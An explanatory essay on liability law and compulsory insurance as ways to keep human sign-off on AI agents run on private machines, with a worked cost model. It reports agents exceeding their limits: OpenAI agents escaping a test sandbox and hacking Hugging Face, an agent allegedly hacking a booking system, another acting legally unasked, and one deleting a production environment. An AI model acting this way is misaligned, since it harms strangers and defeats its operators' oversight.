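# Liability and compulsory insurance as deterrents to running local AI agents without human sign-off

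## What is the proposal, and why aim it at agents on private machines?

Liability law determines who pays when one person's activity harms another. One proposal would extend it to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) that people run on their own computers without a human approving their actions. Whoever runs such an agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if they were not careless, and would have to carry insurance to cover that harm. The proposal is meant to make it cheaper to have a person approve an agent's actions than to run the agent without approval.

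Suppose a landscaping company with four employees installs a downloaded AI model on its office computer and connects it to the firm's email, bookkeeping program and bank account. The software pays suppliers, invoices customers and collects what they owe by direct debit. For the first few weeks the owner reviews and approves every payment and debit. This takes her half an hour a day and the software is nearly always right, so in the second month she turns off the approval step. Some weeks later the software confuses a customer with a former client, a bakery with almost the same name whose debit authorization is still on file, and takes €18,000 from the bakery's account. The bank reverses the debit within days, but by then the bakery's wage payments have bounced, its flour supplier has stopped delivering, and three days of closure have cost it €6,000.

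The software in this story is a *local agent*, an AI system that takes actions through software tools and runs on hardware its user controls. It is built on an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. The landscaping firm is the *operator*, because it runs the agent and sets its task and permissions. The *developer* is whoever trained and released the model, quite possibly an overseas company that doesn't know the landscaping firm exists. *Sign-off* means that a person with the power to refuse an action approves it before it takes effect. If the owner stops requiring sign-off, the agent's work becomes *unsupervised automation*.

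The landscaper is hypothetical, but this kind of software is fairly ordinary. OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger, lets a chatbot act on its user's computer and across the internet, for example by sending emails, reading messages and ordering tickets (Goldman, *Fortune*, 2026). According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, one owner's OpenClaw agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car while he slept, and another filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial without being asked. Agents can also harm strangers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian asked his agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

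OpenClaw is only partly local. The program on the user's machine passes messages between apps, tools and an external language model, so a company that hosts the model may still be an intermediary. If the owner switches to a downloaded model, that company is no longer involved.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

That company matters because it could enforce a limit. If a government decided that no agent may move money without sign-off, a firm that hosts a model could build the rule into its service and cut off customers who evade it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. A developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the provider's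 usage policy "is a document, not a control". The new holder can build the copy into an agent with tool access without the developer's knowledge.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Developers can ship filters and monitors with the weights, but users can trivially disable them, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove safeguards.

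Sign-off is even easier to remove. Researchers are trying to train models so that harmful abilities are hard to restore, one of several research programs that Casper and colleagues survey. But an approval step is usually a setting in the program around the model, so tamper-resistant training would not have stopped the landscaper from turning hers off with a click.

Other outsiders can see little of what agents on private machines do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that companies renting out computing power could ask large customers to prove that they have oversight measures in place, since large deployments consume noticeable resources. An agent on an office computer doesn't use enough to be noticed. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They concluded that the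 most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few cloud providers that host frontier models. They add that outsiders have less to observe as agents move from the cloud to private hardware.

A liability rule needs none of this access. Nobody has to know in advance that the landscaper runs an agent, or inspect her computer. Once harm has occurred, there is a victim with a reason to complain and, in this case, a bank statement with the firm's name on it. If the owner expects that, it may affect her decision to switch the approvals off. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains the economics in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview about AI developers. Buyers and sellers ignore harm to third parties because the price of a product doesn't reflect it, and making the responsible party pay should lead it to take roughly the right amount of precaution. Many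 harms by agents, however, will leave no record like the bank statement to show who was responsible.

### Two reasons to keep a person approving

A simpler reason to require sign-off is that it may prevent accidents. An owner who glances at the bakery's name might notice that the bakery no longer buys from her. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A person with the power to refuse might have prevented this. Bollinger and colleagues also report that operators review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, so the benefit depends on whether the person approving still checks the work.

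The other reason is the risk that people gradually lose influence over society, which could happen without any accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in part because they need people to run. Labor has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending, which those wages largely finance, makes up around 70% of it. Workers can strike or refuse, consumers can go elsewhere, and many small decisions depend on someone's judgment. If AI systems take over the work and the decisions, people gradually lose that influence, even if every system does what its owner asked and none seizes power.

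They think firms that insist on strict human oversight would probably be at a significant competitive disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Even where firms keep oversight, it may not work, because AI labor will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. They also point out that an employer of people already faces minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, while an employer of AI systems faces few equivalents.

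They would like governments to measure, among other things, "unsupervised AI spending", to which the landscaper's agent would contribute every day. Their possible remedies include rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, and progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue to redistribute income and subsidize human participation in key sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind others. They also see a danger in taxation, since a state that lives off AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

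Liability is not on Kulveit and colleagues' list, though like the tax it would make unsupervised automation more expensive relative to the supervised kind. Unlike the tax, damages are owed only after someone is injured. An agent that handles the landscaper's money for ten years without injuring anyone generates no damages, yet on Kulveit and colleagues' account those ten years are part of the problem, a loss that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) does not recognize. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The accident argument does not need that assumption, and it is the one that a liability rule can address directly.

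### Who pays the bakery

The strength of the bakery's claim depends on the liability rule. Under *negligence*, the landscaper is liable only if she failed to take reasonable care, and the bakery has to prove it. It might argue that a careful business requires human sign-off for debits above a certain sum, or deletes old authorizations. Courts generally treat a breach of safety standards or industry custom as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, but such norms are still forming for AI. If the landscaper can show that she tested the agent for weeks and found hardly any errors, she may well win, leaving the bakery with its €6,000 loss.

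*Strict liability* means that she pays for the harm whether or not she was careful. Her weeks of testing become irrelevant, and the bakery has to show only that the agent took the money and that the loss followed. The law already treats keepers of wild animals this way.

*Presumed liability* lies between the two. The landscaper is liable unless she proves that she took due care or that something else caused the loss. This differs from negligence when evidence is missing, as it is here because the records of what the agent did are on her computer, where the bakery cannot read them. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability*, a forum post about earlier European plans, says the motive is that victims struggle to prove anyone's fault because AI systems are complex, autonomous and opaque.

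None of these rules helps the bakery if the landscaper is *judgment-proof*, meaning she has too few seizable assets to pay a court award. *Compulsory liability insurance* is a legal duty to hold a policy that pays the people one injures. The landscaper would need a policy before giving the agent access to the bank account, and the insurer would pay the €6,000. Her annual premium would also show her the price of the risk before any accident. The drawback is *moral hazard*, the weaker incentive to take care once an insurer bears the loss.

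### Where the idea comes from

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor writing about medicine, has tied liability to human supervision most directly. In *The Price of Autonomy* (2024), he distinguishes machines that assist a professional from machines that replace one. Software that warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs assists the doctor, and if the warning is wrong, Pasquale thinks the patient should have to prove that the vendor was negligent. Software that blocks the prescription and can't be overridden replaces the doctor's judgment, so he would hold the manufacturer, distributor and retailer strictly liable for preventable harm. He wants to deter hospitals and vendors from automating too early and to keep skilled people supervising. His shorter commentary for Brookings, *When medical robots fail*, argues that compensation is due because a "person in the loop" might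 have avoided the harm.

Pasquale would give vendors some relief. Legislatures could cap damages, and the state could pay the damages or provide cheap insurance where a machine's record meets or exceeds the existing standard of care. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott, whom he answers, would go further and apply only negligence to any machine that is safer than a reasonable person. Abbott wants the law to reward a low accident rate, while Pasquale also wants it to value the professionals who guide and correct the technology over the long run. He accepts that their guidance matters less in driving, where the goal is simple, than in medicine, which involves difficult trade-offs. Paying invoices looks more like driving, so Pasquale's argument applies only weakly to the landscaper if her agent errs less often than her old bookkeeper did and she would catch few of its remaining mistakes.

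Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, had nearly the opposite aim. In a Robohub article, *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (2016), he proposed that when a self-driving system is at fault in a crash, the damages should be double those for the same crash by a human driver. Human-caused accidents cost American motorists about 6 cents a mile in insurance. A system as safe as a person would therefore cost 12 cents, and its maker would have to halve the harm to get back to 6. Templeton wanted to reassure a nervous public and head off detailed safety regulation, which he thought would delay cars that save lives. He would phase out the multiplier over perhaps a decade, and he conceded that it would burden small companies. He did not want to keep people at the wheel, and his scheme shows that a surcharge on machine-caused harm can push makers toward better machines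 as easily as toward more supervision.

The version of the proposal that covers private computers comes from a July 2026 online post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*. It responded to OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the proposed rule, whoever deploys a model would be treated as if they had performed its actions themselves, including a private individual running the Chinese model DeepSeek at home. The aim was to make companies invest in safeguards until the fines fell far below their profits, and to stop them from escaping responsibility by switching to open models. "No-fault" is the wrong label because, as one commenter noted, it usually describes a public compensation fund like New Zealand's, while the post proposes a form of strict liability.

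The post's proposal extends to criminal liability, which drew most of the objections. One reader wrote that an owner whose dog bites someone should pay for the stitches, but the law should not treat the owner as though they had bitten the victim. Another predicted that individuals would set up a limited company to hold the risk. The author replied that people who deploy a model themselves are a tiny share of users and deserve leniency, which more or less concedes the case of the landscaper.

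A better argument from the same discussion is that strict liability removes a reason for companies to avoid studying their models' dangers. Under negligence, such research can give plaintiffs evidence, so a company may prefer not to do it. Under strict liability, the company pays either way. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues more broadly that the threat of lawsuits discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that liability after the event is inadequate without regulation beforehand. That objection is serious where society depends on the defendant's research. It has less force against a landscaper who runs an agent, since nobody depends on her for research, although she too might decide to keep fewer logs.

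*Conditional strict liability* takes the distinction between supervised and unsupervised actions from Pasquale, who would hold vendors strictly liable, and the choice of operators as defendants from the online post, which treats both kinds of action alike. The operator is strictly liable for unsupervised actions, and liable only for negligence where a person signed off. If the owner had looked at the €18,000 debit and approved it, the bakery would have to prove that she was careless. Because she had switched the approvals off, her firm owes the €6,000 however well she had tested the agent.

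## Who is liable today when an unsupervised agent causes harm?

An operator whose agent harms a stranger is usually liable only if the victim can prove negligence. The United States has no federal statute on harm by AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's survey of current rules, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The European Union abandoned its proposed AI liability law in 2025. Courts in both places therefore apply older law on negligence, defective products and unauthorized access to computers.

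### Negligence in the United States

Most American injury law is state law made by judges. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that injury law's principles are flexible enough to cover AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The default principle is negligence. Courts also impose strict liability for a short list of dangerous activities, such as blasting. Before adding an activity to the list, they consider how dangerous it remains when people take care, how common it is, and how much it benefits the community.

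Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Calo was talking about makers, but his reasoning fits operators at least as well. Software that pays invoices is useful and fast becoming ordinary. If a court won't hold its developer strictly liable, as it would a blasting company, it is also unlikely to hold a landscaper who uses the software strictly liable. Product liability law doesn't apply to the landscaper either, because it covers those who make and sell products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot company, not against someone using a chatbot.

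The bakery would therefore have to prove negligence. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A debit from the wrong company's account is similar. But the fault a court might infer is mainly in the software, which the landscaper didn't write and had little reason to distrust.

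Another obstacle for the bakery is that it lost only money. American courts generally refuse to award negligence damages between strangers for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The bakery's lawyer would try to get around this by arguing that the landscaper had interfered with its property by taking the €18,000. If that failed, even a plainly careless operator would owe nothing for the three days of closure. A strict liability statute would solve this only if it stated that it covers financial loss.

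### The comparison with employees

An employer is liable for the wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. If the same rule applied to AI agents, operators would already be close to strictly liable. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explores this comparison. Anyone who delegates a task, whether to staff or to software, has to allow some discretion and has less information than the agent about what it is doing. However, Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

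American law doesn't currently treat an AI agent like an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user. Dickinson Wright points out that this deprives companies of a defense. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting for his own purposes, but a company can't make that argument about a tool.

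Treating the agent as a tool also deprives victims of the automatic liability that employers bear for their employees. That liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and a tool can't commit one. Someone who injures a stranger with a tool is normally liable only for using it carelessly. Dickinson Wright's summary of the cases, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", therefore overstates liability for accidents.

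The summary is more accurate for contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program's order can bind its user even if no person reviewed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answers. Even in that case, the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and the claimant was a customer, whereas the bakery has no contract with the landscaper.

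A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, rejects this excuse. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the system did so autonomously. They may still raise other defenses, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person shares the blame. A Californian landscaper could therefore still rely on her weeks of testing, and the bakery would still have to prove her negligent.

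### What the supplier owes the operator

An operator who has to compensate a victim may be unable to recover the money from the AI's supplier. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under such a clause, the customer bears the loss rather than the provider. The clause doesn't bind a victim who never agreed to it, so the victim can still try to sue the provider.

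People who download a model are in much the same position and have nobody to negotiate with. Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, provides software "as is" and disclaims liability for damages as far as the law allows. Under her license, the landscaper might have accepted the whole risk when she installed the model.

### Hacking and the Hugging Face breach

Of the harms agents can cause, Congress has paid most attention to break-ins. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. The evaluation organization METR investigated and found that about 700 agents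 carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI attributed the attack to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

OpenAI was both developer and operator here, so there is no need to decide which role should carry the liability. Intent is harder to establish. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorization, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under it. But an agent has no intent in the usual legal sense, and the company running it may not know about a break-in. Ohm told the senators that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written with human perpetrators in mind.

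It can also be unclear who has to authorize an agent's access to a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 over a browser agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts. The companies dispute whether the customer's permission is enough or the website has to agree as well. This question can arise even when the operator approves every purchase.

Plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI under other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition statutes. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to bar new models that lack safety guardrails approved by a third party. Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October over what OpenAI had told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas followed on 23 October, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan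 Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). No court had decided the states' claims by late November.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents and safeguards. Both companies had disclosed incidents themselves, but a person whose agent attacked someone from a home computer would have little reason to publish a technical report about it.

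### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the September hearing. He had called OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face test "reckless" in a letter to the company, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His legislation would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, which summarizes his newspaper article on the plan.

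Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. MeriTalk describes separate standards for operators and developers:

- An operator would come under provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable, criminally and civilly, for failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent was capable of hacking.

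The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offense.

The developer's standard is close to negligence, since it depends on what a reasonable company would have known and done. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability", but a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. The operator's standard is harder for a plaintiff to meet, because recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. MeriTalk's wording of the provision requires the agent itself to be reckless, which makes little sense for software. Hawley's article applies the test to the user's decision to deploy the agent, which is more workable.

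The bakery would get nothing on either reading. The landscaper's agent misused an authorization that was on file, which is a mistake rather than a break-in, and it would be hard to call her reckless for trusting software that had worked well for weeks. The case of the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness class's booking system is closer to what the bill is meant to cover. If that had happened in the United States, a prosecutor would still have to show that he knew the agent might do something like that.

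Ohm would go further. He suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also recommended strict liability for both when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. Operators would then be strictly liable, but only for a small part of the harm agents can do. An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. It has separate provisions on developer and deployer liability.

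The Hawley-Murphy bill is not law, and reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have, while LaCasse describes plans to do so. Little time remains, because the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*) and bills not passed by then lapse. Murphy's party will then control both chambers, which may help a second attempt.

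### What the European Union considered and what it adopted

In an October 2020 resolution, the European Parliament asked for a law very close to the proposal discussed here. Its draft regulation would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to hold liability insurance. Operators couldn't avoid liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond their control, would excuse them. They would owe at most €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for damaged property or for serious immaterial harm that led to economic loss.

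Under the draft, the landscaper would have counted as an operator because she benefits from the system and has some control over its risk. She would have been strictly liable only if her kind of agent appeared on an official list. Otherwise, she would have been liable unless she proved that she was not at fault. The Parliament wanted the list to reflect how severe and how likely the harm was, how the system was used, and how autonomously it made decisions.

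The resolution wasn't binding, and in September 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder measure, the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier for victims to prove their case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Strict liability for operators and compulsory insurance would have been considered in a review five years later. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, including the planned review, because it foresaw no agreement.

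Member states must write Directive 2024/2853 on product liability into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that come onto the market or into service after that date, so an agent already on sale in the summer of 2026 stays under the old rules. If a government is late, victims there can't normally rely on the directive against a private company until the national law is in force.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless, and it counts software and AI systems as products. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative or, if there is neither, against a company that stores and ships the product. Distributors and online marketplaces can be liable in some circumstances. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original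 manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service is liable as a manufacturer.

Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive eases this burden. A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

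The directive has a large gap for local agents because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent program therefore isn't liable under it. The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds such software into a product it sells. It is less clear how far the exemption protects companies that release open-weight models, because a free download can still be part of a business.

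The directive does not list operators as defendants, but some might count as manufacturers, because the definition includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. A logistics company that assembles an agent from a downloaded model and its own code could therefore be the manufacturer of that agent. The landscaper, who installed a program and connected it to her bank account, probably is not a manufacturer.

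The bakery couldn't use the directive even against a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss doesn't qualify. Member states may make operators strictly liable on grounds other than a defective product, but the directive doesn't require them to.

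The United Kingdom is moving in a similar direction. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission of England and Wales opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products however they are supplied, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports. The consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027, proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. These proposals, too, mainly concern producers.

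### Cars that drive themselves

Road traffic is the closest parallel, where people already have to pay for harm caused by machines even if nobody proves they were at fault, and where insurance is compulsory. Britain and Germany have both adapted their rules to automated driving.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, perhaps the manufacturer. Any dispute about the software is between companies that can afford experts, and the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for it to be resolved.

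Some of the act's details would suit local agents. If the accident happened because the policyholder made software changes that the policy forbids, or failed to install an update they ought to have known was safety-critical, the insurer can limit its liability to them. It may also be able to reclaim from them what it paid to others. A similar rule could discourage operators from removing a model's safeguards. Under the act, someone who carelessly lets the car start driving itself when they shouldn't, and so is wholly to blame for the accident, also can't claim for their own injuries. Most of these rules are not yet in everyday use, because the government plans to bring the newer Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up the authorization of self-driving vehicles, fully into force only in 2027.

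Germany applies a stricter rule to all cars. A vehicle's keeper is liable for harm from its operation even without fault, unless force majeure caused the accident, and must insure against that liability. The victim can claim directly from the insurer. The driver is also liable unless he proves that he was not at fault. When legislators allowed automated driving, they kept these rules but doubled the caps on the keeper's strict liability for harm caused by an automated driving function. The cap rises from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage.

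Germany's higher liability ceiling for automated driving does not raise the compensation for most accidents, unlike the doubled damages that Brad Templeton proposed. A victim with €50,000 in medical bills receives €50,000 whether a person or the car was driving. The higher ceiling matters only in a catastrophe, so it gives an ordinary keeper little reason to drive by hand.

### Where a person's approval changes the result

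None of the rules described here that are in force makes an operator strictly liable just because nobody approved the harmful action. AB 316 stops an operator in California from arguing that the AI is to blame, but the victim has to prove the same things whether or not a person approved the action. Under the EU's product directive, liability depends on whether the product was defective. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, it would depend on what operators and developers knew and how they behaved.

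The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have drawn nearly the same line as conditional strict liability, although it offered victims only a presumption to help with proof. The presumption would have applied when an AI system's output caused the damage directly. The directive's preamble excluded cases in which the system only gave information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted, leaving those cases to ordinary law. It did not specify how seriously the person had to consider the advice.

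Traffic law distinguishes between a person driving and a machine driving by who controls the vehicle, not by who approved a particular maneuver. In Germany, if a driverless car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to propose a maneuver to a human supervisor, who assesses it and decides whether to approve it. The supervisor's approval doesn't lower the ceiling on the keeper's liability. Germany also requires cars with a driver to record when control passes between the driver and the automated system, and accident victims can obtain the data if they need it for a claim. Conditional strict liability would need a similar record of approvals, kept where the landscaper couldn't edit it.

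In an ordinary negligence case, sign-off is one piece of evidence among many, and it can count against the operator, so a cautious lawyer might even advise against it. If the landscaper had approved the debit, the bakery could argue that any attentive person would have noticed the wrong name. Because she switched approvals off, the bakery has to challenge her general decision to do without them, which she can defend with weeks of good results.

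## When does liability make sign-off cheaper than removing it?

An operator deciding whether to keep sign-off compares the cost of someone's time on every action with what the operator may have to pay for some of the errors that person would have caught. The liability rule affects only the second cost.

The comparison needs five quantities:

- s is the cost of one sign-off, meaning the approver's time plus any cost of delay.
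- p0 is the chance that an action causes harm if nobody approves it.
- p1 is the chance that it causes harm if somebody does.
- h is the harm to other people from one such error.
- q is the chance that the operator ends up paying for it. Victims may not notice the harm, may not find out who caused it, or may not bother to sue, so q is usually below 1.

Assume for now that the operator can pay any award in full, knows all five figures and cares only about average cost.

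Under strict liability for everything, an unsupervised action costs the operator q·h·p0 in damages on average. A supervised action costs s for the sign-off plus q·h·p1 for the errors that the approver misses. The operator therefore keeps sign-off when

s < q·h·(p0 − p1).

Under conditional strict liability, an operator whose approver was careful owes nothing, so a supervised action costs only s. The operator keeps sign-off when

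s < q·h·p0.

Sign-off is worth more to the operator here because it ends her liability for every error, including those the approver misses. Victims bear the losses from missed errors.

Brad Templeton's doubled damages for self-driving cars suggest a third rule. The operator is strictly liable for everything but pays twice the harm if nobody approved the action. An unsupervised action then costs 2·q·h·p0, and the operator keeps sign-off when

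s < q·h·(2·p0 − p1).

Of the three rules, this one gives the operator the strongest reason to keep sign-off, as long as the approver catches at least some errors. Someone harmed by an error the approver let through can still claim compensation, which they can't do under conditional strict liability.

### An example with invoices

An example with invented figures shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a firm's agent pays invoices and collects debts. An employee who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each transaction, so s is $2. Without this check, one transaction in 1,000 goes wrong and costs a stranger $5,000. The employee catches half of these errors, so p0 is 0.1% and p1 is 0.05%.

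| Rule | Most the firm would pay for one sign-off if it always pays for harm (q = 1) | Lowest q at which a $2 sign-off survives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for everything | $2.50 | 0.8 |
| Conditional strict liability | $5.00 | 0.4 |
| Doubled damages for unsupervised actions | $7.50 | about 0.27 |

Under strict liability for everything, the firm keeps sign-off only if it expects to pay for more than four in five harmful errors. Conditional strict liability lowers that threshold to two in five, and doubled damages lower it to just over one in four.

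The margin is narrow even for a firm that always pays the damages it owes. The landscaper in the earlier example spent half an hour a day on approvals, enough for ten transactions at three minutes each. Over 250 working days, the approvals cost her $5,000 and prevent 1.25 harmful errors, which would cause $6,250 of harm. If she is strictly liable for all of that harm, keeping the approvals saves her $1,250 a year. If one victim in four never claims, her saving in damages falls to about $4,700 and she is better off without the approvals.

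Errors can also cost the operator herself money, for instance if the agent pays the same invoice twice. She has a reason to prevent those losses under any liability rule. If checking prevents 50 cents of these losses per transaction, the lowest q at which she keeps sign-off falls from 0.8 to 0.6 under strict liability for everything, and from 0.4 to 0.3 under conditional strict liability.

A bigger difficulty is that she doesn't know p0. In her first month the agent handles about 200 transactions. If it makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 transactions on average, the month has an 82% chance of passing without one. An agent ten times safer would probably produce the same clean record. The liability rule affects her decision only through her estimate of the risk, and a clean first month can easily make that estimate too low.

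### What happens as agents improve

Suppose a better model cuts both error rates to a tenth, so that p0 is 0.01% and p1 is 0.005%. Even if the firm always pays for the harm, one sign-off is then worth 25 cents to it under strict liability for everything, 50 cents under conditional strict liability, and 75 cents under doubled damages. A $2 sign-off costs the firm more than it saves under all three rules. At $40 an hour, 75 cents buys a little over a minute of the employee's attention.

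A legislature could respond by raising the damages multiplier. To keep the $2 sign-off cheaper than removing it, damages for unsupervised errors would have to exceed 4.5 times the harm. After another tenfold improvement, they would have to exceed 40 times the harm, which no legislature is likely to accept for a misdirected payment.

Firms would keep sign-off longer for large transactions. With the original error rates and certain payment, a $2 check is worthwhile under strict liability for everything if an error would do more than $4,000 of harm. After the tenfold improvement, that threshold rises to $40,000, compared with $20,000 under conditional strict liability and about $13,300 under doubled damages. Firms would therefore keep approvals for a few big payments and drop them for the rest, much as many companies already require a second signature above a certain sum. This is a sensible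 way to prevent accidents, but most of the work would go ahead without human approval.

But operators may also give better agents more power, so each error could do more harm. If errors become ten times rarer and each does ten times as much harm, sign-off is worth as much as before.

### Why negligence has little effect on the decision to automate

Negligence is the usual rule today. Shavell (1980) explained its main weakness here in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, which compared how well the two rules reduce accident losses. He separates *care*, the precautions people take while they do something, from *activity level*, how much of it they do. A driver takes care by slowing down at a crossing and lowers her activity level by driving fewer miles.

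In theory, strict liability and negligence lead to the same amount of care. Under strict liability, people pay for both their precautions and the accidents that still happen, so they add precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, if courts require exactly that much care, people take it because it is cheaper than being liable.

Negligence and strict liability affect activity levels differently. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents she still causes, so an extra trip doesn't increase her expected damages. Under strict liability it does, because she is liable for those accidents however carefully she drove. Courts applying negligence could in principle consider whether a trip was worth making, but they rarely do, and look instead at how she drove.

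A similar difference affects the landscaper's decision about how much to delegate. If courts consider only whether she tested the agent and set sensible limits, and she did both, she owes no damages whether or not anyone approves the payments. Removing sign-off then saves her $2 a transaction.

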